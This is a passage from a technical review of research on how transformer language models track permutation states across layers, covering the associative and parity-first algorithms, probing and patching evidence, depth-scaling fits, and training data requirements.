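| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 8 | 19% | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 23 | 10 | 4% | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 24 | 20 | 1% | 46% |

The losses are again relative to chance. They come from deleting a single direction, so they measure how sensitive the model is to that direction, not whether it needs the bracket depth. The gap didn't appear on every task. On parity and S3, both peaks for Pythia-160M were at the last layer, and the losses there were less than 4%.

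We would expect a gap of this kind in a model that merges segments, because a state can be readable for many layers but matter to the rest of the sequence in only one of them. In the example with eight updates, position 3 has its final state after the second merge, and the third merge uses that state to compute the one at position 7. The state remains readable at position 3 in every later layer because the residual stream carries it forward. Deleting it before the third merge would ruin the answer at position 7, while deleting it afterwards would affect only the answer at position 3.

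Deleting state information may be especially difficult in the middle of a network. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examined how pretrained language models represent the likely hidden state of a hidden Markov model. Probes restricted to the few directions in which the vectors varied most did worst in the middle layers, which suggests that the information was spread over many directions there. Recovering most of it took 64 to 128 directions.

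### The cost of a state that forms late

Even if a state is readable and the model uses it, it may come too late in the network to help the lower layers, because nothing flows back down to them. If a 12-layer model first works out a state at layer 8, only the layers above can use it, so the next token passes through its first eight layers without access to that state. Mozer and colleagues argue that this is a basic weakness of transformers.

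The main example is the word "bank". Someone takes a fishing rod to the bank, and the model has to answer whether there is a cash machine there. To answer correctly, it must first work out that this is a river bank, then use that meaning while it processes the question. If the meaning becomes clear only in a deep layer, the lower layers may already have connected "bank" with "cash machine".

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma-2-9B short texts with a clue to the meaning of a word, followed by a yes-or-no question about it. Adding as many as five unrelated sentences sharply reduced the model's accuracy. Blocking its attention to the clue, five layers at a time, also reduced accuracy when those layers were in the first half of the network, but made no difference when they were in the second. Starting around layer 20, roughly halfway up, they could also predict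 the model's answer from the final token.

So the model's answer seems to be determined about halfway through the layers, and a word's meaning has to be clear by then. To find where the meaning becomes clear, Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a new prompt and has the model generate a description of it. With the unrelated sentences, the descriptions matched the right meaning at a later layer. The descriptions were also worse for questions the model got wrong.

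In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used two-step questions, such as naming the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The model first has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Using Patchscopes, they found that the first answer usually appeared in the early layers and the second in later ones. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the two answers appeared on average at layers 8 and 17 when the model answered the question correctly.

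Biran and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the model could apply its middle layers again with the first answer already available. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. Because success with any of the many possible choices counted, this is an upper limit on what a fixed rule for choosing layers could achieve. It still shows that these models often had the necessary information but not enough suitable layers left to use it.

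The final answer sometimes becomes readable before the intermediate ones. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. They suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select among them. They found no such reversal with two-step questions.

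This is more of a problem for factual questions, where a model can guess the final answer from associations, than for permutations. If the updates are random, the final state can't appear early by association, because the model has no information about it until it has combined all of them. For objects in ordinary text, however, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed CodeLlama-13B and found no layer-by-layer build-up of states.

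The associative algorithm partly answers Mozer and colleagues, as they acknowledge. In a scan, the computation at a position doesn't require the previous state to be computed first, and each segment product is ready one layer before another position fetches it. But computing the state still uses up layers, which leaves fewer for any computation that comes after it. If a 12-layer model needs three layers to use a state, the state has to be ready after layer 9. By then, the sequential algorithm can handle 10 updates and the associative algorithm 512.

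Mozer and colleagues reply that the proofs for logarithmic depth show only that such solutions exist, not that models learn them. Li and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection for permutations. Mozer and colleagues also concede that transformers can avoid the problem in two other ways. A model can often look back at the original text instead of maintaining a state. It can also store the state in separate parts, such as one location for each object, and update each part independently. They add that newer models make the "bank" error much less often, though they still see it as a sign of a basic limitation.

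Another response is to change the architecture so that results from later layers can return to earlier ones. In *T^2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) feed a vector from a later layer at one token into an earlier layer at the next. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a similar design that passes on the final layer's vector.

Cai and colleagues tested their model on a task that requires using each state as soon as it is computed. The input begins with a dictionary that assigns a random four-letter string to each of the 120 permutations in S5. The model then reads up to 32 updates and has to output every state along with its string. The dictionary changes with each sequence, so the model can't memorize it. A four-layer version of the new architecture was almost always right on sequences of the lengths used in training. A four-layer transformer and an LSTM with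 the same number of parameters failed, even with more than twice as many training steps.

Four merges cover only 16 updates, so the transformer would have run out of layers on the longer sequences anyway. Its failure therefore doesn't clearly show how much late states hurt performance. The LSTM, in contrast, can track the state, but it has to fit the whole dictionary into a fixed-size memory. Feeding states back also slows training. A standard transformer processes all the tokens of a training sequence at once, but with feedback each token depends on a deep result from the one before. Cai and colleagues approximate these results by running the looped layers 16 times over the whole sequence.

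## Models that compute parity first

In some of the models that Li and colleagues trained, a probe can read the parity of a state several layers before it can read the state itself. These models seem to compute the parity of every state in a few early layers and find the rest of each state by merging segments. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm, and they know of no earlier proposal to track permutations this way.

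### Two registers

Parity is a sum modulo 2, so all positions can count their odd updates at the same time, but the model must then convert each count into a parity. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) reports that Hahn proved limits on how well self-attention can handle parity as inputs grow, and that Chiang and Cholak overcame these limits with extra depth and feed-forward computation.

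*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that counts the ones in its input and marks the position matching that count, *k*. One attention head then gives more weight to odd-numbered positions, and another gives more weight to even-numbered ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if *k* is odd and negative if *k* is even. For an input of even length *n*, this difference is smaller than 2/*n*², or 0.0002 for 100 updates. The sign is always correct, but a network that used this method would have to amplify a very small difference.

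Li and colleagues describe the parity-associative algorithm as if each vector had two registers:

$$h_{t,l} = (\epsilon_{t,l},\ \kappa_{t,l}).$$

The register ε holds the parity of the state $s_t$, which stays the same once the early layers have computed it. The register κ holds the "parity complement", meaning whatever else the model needs to identify the state. It starts as the update, $\kappa_{t,0} = a_t$, and grows by merging:

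$$\kappa_{t,l} = \text{comp}(\kappa_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\ \kappa_{t,\,l-1}).$$

The fetch distances are the same as in the associative algorithm, but nobody knows what rule "comp" stands for. Li and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, because different training runs seem to represent the complement differently. The way probe accuracy varies with sequence length makes them suspect that the rule is brittle and perhaps relies on heuristics or memorization.

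Reliable rules do exist. In S3, the signed count from the two-layer solution would work as the complement, since the parities supply the signs. Merging two counts then means adding them modulo 3. For the eight updates in the running example, the signed counts are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 1. Adding neighbours gives 1, 2, 0 and 1, then 0 and 1, and finally 1. The last state has even parity and a signed count of 1, so it is the 3-cycle 231, as before.

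A similar trick works for S5. The model can treat each update as an even permutation *n* followed by either nothing or the swap *b* = 21345, and replace *n* with *bnb* if the state before the update is odd. It can then merge the even permutations by ordinary composition and apply the swap at the end if the final parity is odd. There are 60 even permutations, so a lookup table for merging two of them needs 3,600 entries instead of 14,400, but the number of merges stays the same.

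It is unclear whether any trained model does something like this. In S3, a model that has computed the parities could skip the merging and add up all the signed counts in one more layer. The patching results suggest that the trained models merge anyway.

### Patching sequences with the same or opposite parity

The clean and corrupted sequences in the patching experiments differ only in $a_0$. If the two versions of $a_0$ have the same parity, every later state keeps its parity and only the complement changes. Li and colleagues therefore plotted these pairs separately from the pairs with opposite parity.

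When parity was the same, both groups of models showed the exponential boundary. The complement therefore moves through the parity-first models in the same way as the whole state moves through the associative models.

When the original and corrupted sequences had opposite parity, the associative models showed the same curve, as expected if they compute parity along with the rest of the state. The parity-first models showed a pattern closer to the L shape of a parallel method. In the earliest layers, restoring the start of the sequence was enough to give the answer the right parity. After about layers 3 to 5, this no longer worked because the last position already held the parity of the corrupted sequence.

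Patches in another region, in the middle, restored the complement but not the parity. Suppose the clean answer is 231, the corrupted answer is 132, and the complement is the place of the third object. The patched model gets the third object's place, which is first, from the clean run, but keeps the odd parity of the corrupted run. It should therefore answer 321. The patching score compares only the other two answers, which explains why it is intermediate in this region. Li and colleagues confirmed that patches there lead specifically to predictions with the wrong parity. In the final version of the paper, they add that the patching results varied little across 200 pairs of S3 sequences.

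### When parity becomes readable

The probe results match the patching results. In parity-first models trained on S3, the state probe assigns the correct state a probability of about one third from around layer 2 onward. Three of the six states have each parity, so a probe would assign this probability if the vector contained the parity and nothing else about the state.

In the associative models, parity becomes readable by a linear probe only at the last layer or not at all. The second case is possible even though the state determines parity, because a linear probe needs a single flat boundary between all the even states and all the odd ones. For example, if the model places the six states at the corners of a hexagon, alternating between even and odd, a linear classifier can identify each corner, but no straight line separates the even corners from the odd ones.

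### Parity heads

The parity-first models also have attention heads that focus almost entirely on odd updates. Li and colleagues call them parity heads, and they score each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gives significantly more attention to odd updates than to even ones. These are the three highest scores in each kind of model, with layers numbered from 0:

| Group | Mechanism | Highest scores | Layers |
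|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Parity first | 90.1%, 86.4%, 67.1% | 1, 1, 0 |
| S3 | Associative | 3.3%, 3.0%, 2.0% | 0, 2, 11 |
| S5 | Parity first | 83.6%, 80.6%, 50.3% | 3, 3, 2 |
| S5 | Associative | 5.9%, 3.8%, 3.2% | 0, 0, 0 |

The layers fit the other evidence reasonably well. In Pythia, the feed-forward step can't use a layer's attention output until the next layer, so a count from layer 0 or 1 could not become a parity before layer 1 or 2. The S5 heads are two layers higher, which may be why patching across both groups indicates a slightly later stage than the S3 probe does.

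It is less clear how these heads produce a parity. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head that attended only to odd updates and averaged identical vectors would return the same result for three odd updates as for thirty. To recover the number of odd updates, it must also give some weight to a fixed token, as in Liu and colleagues' construction, or use positional information. Some heads respond mainly to odd updates in one part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end, so the model may count separate stretches and combine their parities.

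A head can also score low and still help compute parity. Liu and colleagues' construction spreads its attention evenly over all the updates and marks the odd ones in the vectors it averages, so it would score close to zero. The probes are therefore better evidence than the scores that the associative models don't compute parity early.

### A prism and four clusters

Li and colleagues plotted the vectors from the last or second-to-last layer of parity-first models trained on S3 to see what the complement looks like. The six states formed a triangular prism, with the three even states at the corners of one triangular face and the three odd states at the corners of the other. The direction between the two faces encodes parity, and the three edges between them, each joining an even state to an odd one, encode the complement.

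The pairs of states that shared an edge varied from model to model. In one model, the pairs were 123 and 213, 312 and 132, and 231 and 321. Li and colleagues point out that swapping the first two digits turns each state into its partner, and they suggest that the model may have learned to build S3 from this swap and a 3-cycle.

More simply, the states in each pair have the same last digit, so the edge shows where the third object is. Parity then determines the order of the other two. There are only six ways to pair the even states with the odd ones, and each has a similar meaning. Three show where a particular object is, and the other three show which object is in a particular place. The models' pairings may therefore be inconsistent just because there are several equally good ways to describe the same state.

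The edges alone are not enough to merge segments. Suppose the earlier segment is 231, which moves the third object to first place, and the later segment leaves the third object where it is. If the later segment is 123, the product is 231 and the third object ends up in first place. If it is 213, the product is 132 and the third object ends up in second place. The merge therefore needs the parity of the later segment. This fits Zhang and Li's theorem on summaries that a model can merge, which rules out any summary of S3 with just these three values. The positions involved in the merge already hold the parities of the states at the start and end of the later segment. The later segment is even if those parities are equal and odd otherwise.

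The analysis of S5 is much less complete. In the second-to-last layer of one parity-first model, Li and colleagues again found symmetry between even and odd states, but with four clusters instead of three. The clusters depend on the position of the digit 1 in the state, which indicates the object now in first place. States with the fourth or fifth object in first place share a cluster. Together, the cluster and the parity narrow the state to either 12 or 24 possibilities, so the model must distinguish among these in directions that the three-dimensional plot leaves out.

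### Parity first in training too

Models that compute parity first also learn it first. Li and colleagues followed two Pythia models during training on S5. The parity-first model learned to predict parity over full 100-update sequences before it learned the states, while the associative model learned both together. Both models improved by handling progressively longer sequences rather than by getting slightly better at every length.

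It makes sense for a model to learn parity before the state. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible answers, which lowers the training loss at each position by ln 2, or about 0.69, in both S3 and S5. In S3, this is 39% of the loss of a model that guesses at random, but in S5 it is only 14%. Still, once the model can count odd updates reliably, it gets this reduction at every position without merging.

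Li and colleagues found that, despite the early gain from computing parity first, the associative models tended to converge faster and usually ended with a lower loss.

All five of the four-layer transformers that Zhang and Li trained on S5 learned to tell odd states from even ones, but beyond a short prefix they did not learn to distinguish the 60 states in each class. Four layers can combine only 16 updates by pairwise merging, whereas they can compute parity over the whole sequence, so these models may have had too few layers to work out the rest of the state.

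Parity is not a guaranteed first step, either. When He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on S5 with a target at every position, only some runs learned it:

| Sequence length | Runs that learned parity |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 of 3 |
| 32 | 6 of 8 |
| 64 | 5 of 8 |
| 128 | 8 of 8 |
| 256 | 0 of 3 |

The failures at length 256 mean little, because the training budget there was too small even for commutative groups.

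When the final state was the only target, He and colleagues could not get models to learn parity at lengths 16 to 64. Accuracy on parity stayed at about 50% whether they trained on parity alone, trained for 120,000 steps, or trained on parity before the full task. The likely reason is that if a model misses even one random update, the parity of the others gives no information about the parity of the total. With a target at every position, the model can first learn the parity of one or two updates and extend its count from there.

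### What decides which mechanism a model learns

The same kind of model can learn either mechanism. Li and colleagues found that GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. In some cases, changing only the order of the training data changed which mechanism a model learned.

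These comparisons don't show which features of the two families are responsible. Pythia differs from GPT-2 in how it encodes positions, in running attention and the feed-forward step in parallel, and in using separate weights for reading and writing tokens. Li and colleagues mention these differences but don't test them separately.

Researchers steered models toward the parity-associative algorithm by training them to predict only the parity of each state before training them on S3. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights then learned this algorithm. Pretrained Pythia models, which normally favour the associative algorithm, consistently switched to the parity-associative one.

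Another method trained an early layer, such as layer 3, to make parity linearly readable while the model learned the main task. These models also consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm. They usually handled new lengths better if the early layer had to encode both the parity and the original update. This may help because the model still needs the updates to merge them.

Li and colleagues also pushed models toward the associative algorithm by training them on another task first. They generated 100-token documents whose only words were the six permutations of S3. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured certain permutations. The models started from random weights, learned to predict the next token in these documents, and then trained on S3. They all learned the associative algorithm. As a control, other models first trained on random permutations, which have no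 pattern to predict. This didn't change the proportion of models that learned each algorithm, so extra training steps and familiarity with the tokens can't explain the effect.

Li and colleagues got the associative algorithm with two sets of topics that differed in their mix of odd and even permutations. On average, about 89% of the tokens would have been odd in the first set, and about 41% in the second. This is evidence against the explanation that the algorithm resulted from an unusual mix of odd and even permutations in the documents.

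The result is surprising. Word order carries no information in such a document, so the best way to predict the next token is to count the earlier ones. Computing parity also requires counting, so we might have expected this training to favour parity. Pretraining did not make GPT-2 favour the associative algorithm, so predicting text may not be the reason pretrained Pythia favours it.

Li and colleagues also thought that parity might be less useful on short sequences, so training on these first would favour the associative algorithm. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 updates, then 25, 50 and finally 100. Two models learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one, roughly the usual split. After the 25-update stage, all five were perfect on both parity and state. They first differed at the next stage, when only the associative models could already handle 50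 updates. The two kinds of model had therefore probably diverged while both were still perfect on the lengths they were trained on.

The wording of the task can reverse the effect of pretraining. In the final version of the paper, Li and colleagues describe S3 updates with plain English instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" or "Rotate the last item to the front". On this task, pretrained Pythia-160M showed the signs of computing parity first, while the untrained version looked more like the associative algorithm. Both results are the opposite of those on the symbolic task.

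The wording may make parity easier to detect. In S3, every swap is odd and every rotation is even, so a model can count the odd updates by counting the word "swap". But both models had this clue, so it doesn't explain why only the pretrained one seemed to use it. The pretrained model also worked out the states in much earlier layers than it did on the symbolic task. Li and colleagues suspect that it drew on its existing knowledge of language, and perhaps on a state-tracking ability it had already learned from text.

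## How many layers trained models need

With one merge per layer, 12 layers could track more than 4,000 updates, but trained models fall well short. Researchers have measured the gap by training models of different sizes on the same task and finding the longest sequence each can handle.

### Depth and width on A5

The most direct measurements use the A5 task from *The Illusion of State*. Merrill and Sabharwal later reused that paper's task, architecture and data code to measure how many layers A5 requires in practice. They trained transformers with separate weights in each layer to predict the correct state at every position in 100 million A5 sequences.

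One series of models had a width of 512, meaning that each vector held 512 numbers, and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had six layers and widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. For each model, Merrill and Sabharwal recorded the last position at which it still gave the right state at least 95% of the time. They then fitted a line to each series, where *d* is the number of layers, *w* the width and *n* the longest solvable length:

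$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad (r^2 = 0.93)$$

$$n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7 \qquad (r^2 = 0.98)$$

*r*² is the share of the variation the line accounts for. The two series meet at six layers and a width of 512, where both lines give about 23 updates. From there, adding 4.8 layers doubles the solvable length, while doubling the width adds only about seven updates.

To reach 100 updates, a model of width 512 would need about 16 layers, and a six-layer model would need a width of about 840,000. A transformer layer of width *w* usually has about 12*w*² weights, so the 16-layer model would have about 50 million weights and the six-layer model about 50 trillion.

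The figure of 840,000 is a long extrapolation, since the widths tested gave lengths of only about 9 to 30 updates. If the length instead grew as a power of the width, roughly as $w^{0.6}$, the curve could match the fitted line at widths 128 and 1,024 and differ from it by only three updates in between, but it would reach 100 updates at a width of about 7,500. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such power law can hold at every length, but one could still hold at lengths like these.

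Even without extrapolating, adding layers takes fewer extra weights than increasing width. A six-layer model of width 1,024 handles about 30 updates, but it has four times as many weights as a six-layer model of width 512. According to the depth fit, adding two layers to the narrower model would let it handle as many updates with a third more weights.

The depth fit doesn't prove that length grows exponentially with depth, either. If the solvable length at these seven depths were exactly proportional to some power of the depth, a straight line on the same axes would have an *r*² of 0.96, higher than the 0.93 Merrill and Sabharwal report. The two kinds of growth would be easier to tell apart in deeper models. For 1,000 updates, the exponential fit gives 32 layers, while a power law that matches it at 6 and 24 layers gives about 45.

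Merrill and Sabharwal also kept only the best run for each model size, so the fit describes what training can achieve and not what a typical run achieves. The number of runs varied too. In the first set, they trained five models each at 6, 12, 18 and 24 layers, on sequences of up to 128 updates. The 24-layer models reached that ceiling, so a second set, with three models each at 9, 15, 18, 21 and 24 layers, went up to 512. (The main text gives a maximum of 1,024, which doesn't match the appendix.)

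At 24 layers, only three of the eight runs could score above 128. The best of five runs will tend to beat the best of three, so the fit may slightly underestimate the deepest models.

### How the fit compares with theory

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs four more layers each time the input length doubles if every layer has its own weights, and eight more if it repeats a block of layers with the same weights. The trained models needed 4.8 more layers per doubling, so Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that they learned something comparable to the version with separate weights, though slightly less efficient.

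The slopes are similar, but the construction's intercept is five layers and the fit's is almost −16. The table shows how many updates each method can handle at the depths in the experiment.

| Layers | One update per layer | Merrill and Sabharwal's construction | Fit to trained models | One merge per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 23 | 64 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | 36 | 512 |
| 12 | 13 | 2 | 55 | 4,096 |
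| 15 | 16 | 4 | 85 | 32,768 |
| 18 | 19 | 8 | 132 | 262,144 |
| 21 | 22 | 16 | 203 | 2,097,152 |
| 24 | 25 | 16 | 313 | 16,777,216 |

The trained models track many more updates than the construction at every depth. At 32 layers, the fit extrapolates to about 1,000 updates, while the construction guarantees only 64. The two would need the same number of layers, 109, only at about 67 million updates. The trained models must therefore be using a method that needs fewer layers than the construction, at least at these lengths.

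Trained models also do much better than a model that applies one update per layer, but much worse than one that merges pairs perfectly. Six layers take a model from one update to 23, about 1.3 layers per doubling, which is close to perfect merging. After that, each doubling takes 4.8 layers. The fit doesn't explain why this number rises. Longer sequences might need extra layers to find the right segments to merge, or deeper models might need more training to use all their layers.

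The negative intercept also means the line can't hold for very short sequences. The line implies that a model with no layers could track about 10 updates, but such a model sees only one token at a time and could get only the first state right.

### A 12-layer model that tracks 100 updates

The fit gives 55 updates for 12 layers, but Li and colleagues trained 12-layer Pythia models that can track S3 and S5 over nearly 100 updates. S3 is easier to track than A5, but S5 is at least as hard because it contains A5, so any model that can track S5 can also track A5.

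The gap is more surprising given that Li and colleagues required 98% accuracy rather than 95% and used less data (18 million sequences, counting repeats, rather than 100 million). Pythia-160M is wider, at 768, but according to the width fit this would add only about four updates at six layers.

The remaining differences are the architecture, the training settings and Pythia's pretraining on text. Pretraining is a plausible explanation, since a pretrained model already has attention heads that can fetch tokens from particular distances. The two papers differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most, but the comparison shows that needing 16 layers for 100 updates is a result of one training procedure, not a minimum for transformers in general.

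### Two layers on S5

The depth fit would give 13 updates at two layers. The two-layer models of Tirosh and colleagues tracked only six on S5, which supports the idea that the line bends at short lengths. However, their models were narrower, with a width of 256.

Tirosh and colleagues checked whether the models simply needed more training. They trained the same model for 5,000, 40,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, with three runs each. Any gains ended by 100,000 steps. The longest runs used about 102 million sequences, but accuracy was still only about 10% at 12 updates and no better than chance at 16.

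A model with feedback did much better, solving every length up to 16 after 40,000 training steps. It also had two layers, but at each position it received its output distribution from the previous position as an extra input, so its computation could get deeper as the sequence got longer. The feedback added only 7% more parameters, so the original model was probably limited by its depth, not its size.

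### Chains of references

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that depth must grow with the logarithm of the length. In *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024), Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues represent a tracking problem as a graph, with an arrow from each state to every state computed directly from it. They prove that a transformer needs at least ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ layers if the longest path has *n* arrows.

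The proof assumes that a layer can connect two states only if the graph links them directly. At first, each state holds a reference to the one before it. When a layer follows that reference, it also picks up whatever the earlier state has collected, so how far back each state reaches roughly doubles with each layer.

This assumption is strong. The two-layer method for S3 violates it, because attention averages over all earlier updates at once. Mozer and colleagues cite the result without mentioning the assumption, but the result limits only transformers that follow references.

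Fagnou and colleagues tested the prediction on sequences of 128 numbers, divided into 16 blocks of eight. The first block contains random values, and each later block contains the positions of the numbers in the previous block, in shuffled order. From any position, the model has to follow the references back to the first block. The longest chain has 15 links, so the theorem requires four layers.

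Another task gives the model a text describing what is in several boxes and how people then add, remove and move items. The model must list the final contents of every box. In the harder version, instructions such as "Move the contents of Box H to Box F" don't name the items, so the model has to know what was in Box H. This version has up to 31 operations, for which the theorem gives at most five layers.

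| Layers | Chains of references | Boxes, easier version | Boxes, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 65.3% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 83.7% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 84.6% | 97.0% |

The results for chains fit the theorem well. Four layers were nearly always enough, and five solved the task in all four runs.

The results for boxes are less clear. Fagnou and colleagues say that five layers are needed for a perfect score, but the five-layer models scored 97.0%, and they tested no deeper model. Roughly four in five examples in the harder version had at most 15 operations, which helps explain why four layers already did so well. Models scored lower on the version with explicit instructions, perhaps because its texts were longer and the models learned slowly from them.

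Stronger evidence that the layers were needed to follow references comes from a change to the attention mechanism. If *A* is the matrix of attention weights, $A^2$ follows two references in a row, $A^3$ follows three, and so on. Fagnou and colleagues replaced *A* with a multiple of the sum

$$A + \gamma A^2 + \gamma^2 A^3 + \cdots = A(I - \gamma A)^{-1},$$

where γ was 0.9, so that one layer could follow a chain of any length. A single layer of this kind got every chain right. On the harder boxes task, a model with one ordinary layer and one modified layer scored 99.1%, better than five ordinary layers.

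### Starting with short sequences

Even a model with enough layers may not learn to use them. In early experiments, Merrill and Sabharwal could not train transformers directly on long A5 sequences. They therefore trained all the models used in their fits with a curriculum, starting with sequences of two updates, then four, then eight, and so on up to the maximum length.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that later positions mostly add noise to the training signal until a model can predict the earlier ones. The first two positions supply only 0.4% of the targets in a sequence of 512 updates but all of them in a sequence of two, so a model can learn to combine two updates before it has to combine more. Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) used this curriculum for the same reason in *Rotate the Loop*, with looped transformers on A5.

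A curriculum isn't always necessary. Most of Li and colleagues' models trained on sequences of 100 updates from the start and still mastered short sequences before longer ones. Pretraining may have helped, and 100 updates is far fewer than 512.

### How much data a task requires

The effects of depth and training data are easier to separate on a task that needs few layers. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training sequences different networks need to learn addition modulo *m*, which is parity when *m* is 2. One layer is enough to represent modular addition, so a lack of layers can't explain why a deeper model fails to learn it.

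The study looked for the smallest training set, up to a limit of 16 million sequences, from which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random seeds each) learned the task. It took more than 200,000 training runs in total.

The table shows the results for parity when the target at each position was the running total. Sequence lengths ranged from two to the maximum shown.

| Model | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
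|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers | 37 | 439 | 5,200 | 363,800 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, 1 layer | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The LSTM needs fewer sequences when the sequences are longer. It applies the same update at every position, so one sequence of 30 bits gives it 30 examples of that update. The transformer needs far more sequences when they are longer, even though longer sequences contain more targets. For addition modulo 5 with lengths of up to 20, the LSTM needed 80 sequences and the six-layer transformer needed 2 million.

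Without targets at intermediate positions, the six-layer transformer learned parity only for lengths up to 10. The LSTM still learned it for lengths up to 30, from 54 sequences.

Ebrahimi and colleagues asked whether training a model on sequences of one length helps it with other lengths. They added up the number of sequences needed to train a separate model for each length and divided the total by the number needed to train one model on all lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means that training on one length helps with others. For the recurrent networks, the ratio was well above 1 when the targets were running totals or only the final answer. For the transformers, it was about 1 or lower in every format. They found the same pattern for S5, and in transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia.

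A model that merges segments should reuse much of what it learns across lengths, because the first few merges are the same at every length. The low ratios suggest that these transformers learned something less reusable. However, the ratio is hard to interpret when there is a target at every position. A sequence of 20 numbers then also trains the model on every shorter prefix, so each "separate" model learns more than one length.

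On long sequences, the two-layer transformer needed far more data than the six-layer one, although Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the trends as similar. For parity with lengths of up to 30, it needed 31 times as many sequences. When the models could instead write out the running totals after reading the input, as in a chain of thought, the two-layer model needed about 1,100 sequences and the six-layer model about 1,000. Extra layers therefore greatly reduced the data needed when the model had to find each total in a single pass, even though one layer can represent the solution.

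## What models predict beyond the length they can track

Li and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 100 updates. The models are almost perfectly accurate up to some length, usually close to 100 updates, and then their accuracy drops steeply. For each model, Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, once for the state and once for its parity.

Associative models have the same length cutoff for parity and state. Parity-first models have a later cutoff for parity, so at some lengths they still get the parity right but often get the state wrong. The associative models also tended to handle longer sequences.

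Both patterns make sense for models that run out of layers. Suppose a model can merge only 16 updates. At position 30, it holds the product of the last 16, which gives no information about the state because the earlier updates could have produced any permutation. The model should therefore do no better than chance at predicting either the state or its parity. A model that has counted the odd updates separately can still determine the parity, which rules out half of the permutations.

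Zhang and Li studied what transformers predict after tracking fails. The models could track only the first few updates of their training sequences, so most of the failures occurred at positions they had trained on. Unfamiliar lengths therefore can't explain those failures.

### Classes of states

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, as A4 is within S4. For a subgroup *H* and a permutation *q*, the right coset *Hq* contains every result of applying a member of *H* and then *q*. The cosets of *H* are all the same size and together make up the whole group. A4 has two cosets in S4, the 12 even permutations and the 12 odd ones.

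A less obvious example uses the three ways to pair up four objects: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Every permutation in S4 rearranges these pairings, so it corresponds to a member of S3. The permutations 1234, 2143, 3412 and 4321 leave all three pairings unchanged. They form a subgroup called V4, which has six cosets of four permutations each. One coset consists of 2134, 1243, 3421 and 4312, which all exchange 13|24 with 14|23.

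A4 and V4 are normal subgroups, which means that *Hq* = *qH* for every permutation *q*, where *H* is either subgroup. The cosets of a normal subgroup form a group, called a quotient group, because the cosets of two permutations determine the coset of their product. For example, an even permutation followed by an odd one always gives an odd one.

The abelianization of a group is the most detailed quotient in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Its classes are the cosets of the subgroup generated by the commutators. In S4 this subgroup is A4, so the abelianization gives only parity, which leaves 12 possible states. The S3 quotient leaves only four, but a model must account for order to track it.

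### One over the class size

Zhang and Li's main models had four layers, a width of 256 and the same basic design as Pythia. Zhang and Li trained them on sequences of 100 updates drawn uniformly from the whole group, with a target at every position. A model's exact frontier in this study is the longest prefix over which it gets the state right at least 75% of the time at every position. For A4, the frontier was typically only four updates.

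The abelianization of A4 groups its 12 permutations into three classes of four. Over positions 17 to 100, one model trained on A4 predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the right permutation only 24.98% of the time, which is the accuracy of a model that tracks the class and guesses within it. On individual sequences, the model gave the four permutations in the class almost equal probabilities, differing from a uniform distribution by an average of 0.0002 bits.

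The same rule held for other groups. In the table, D4 is the group of symmetries of a square, and SL(2,3) is a group of 24 matrices. The ranges cover two or three training runs per group, and training lasted twice as long for D4, A4 and SL(2,3) as for the other groups.

| Group | Elements | States per class | One over class size | State accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 8 | 8 | 1 | 100% | 98.5–99.5% | same as state |
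| D4 | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.9–50.0% | 99.9–100% |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% | 99.9% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 100% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% | 99.8–100% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.3–1.7% | 79.4–100% |
| A5 | 60 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% | only one class |

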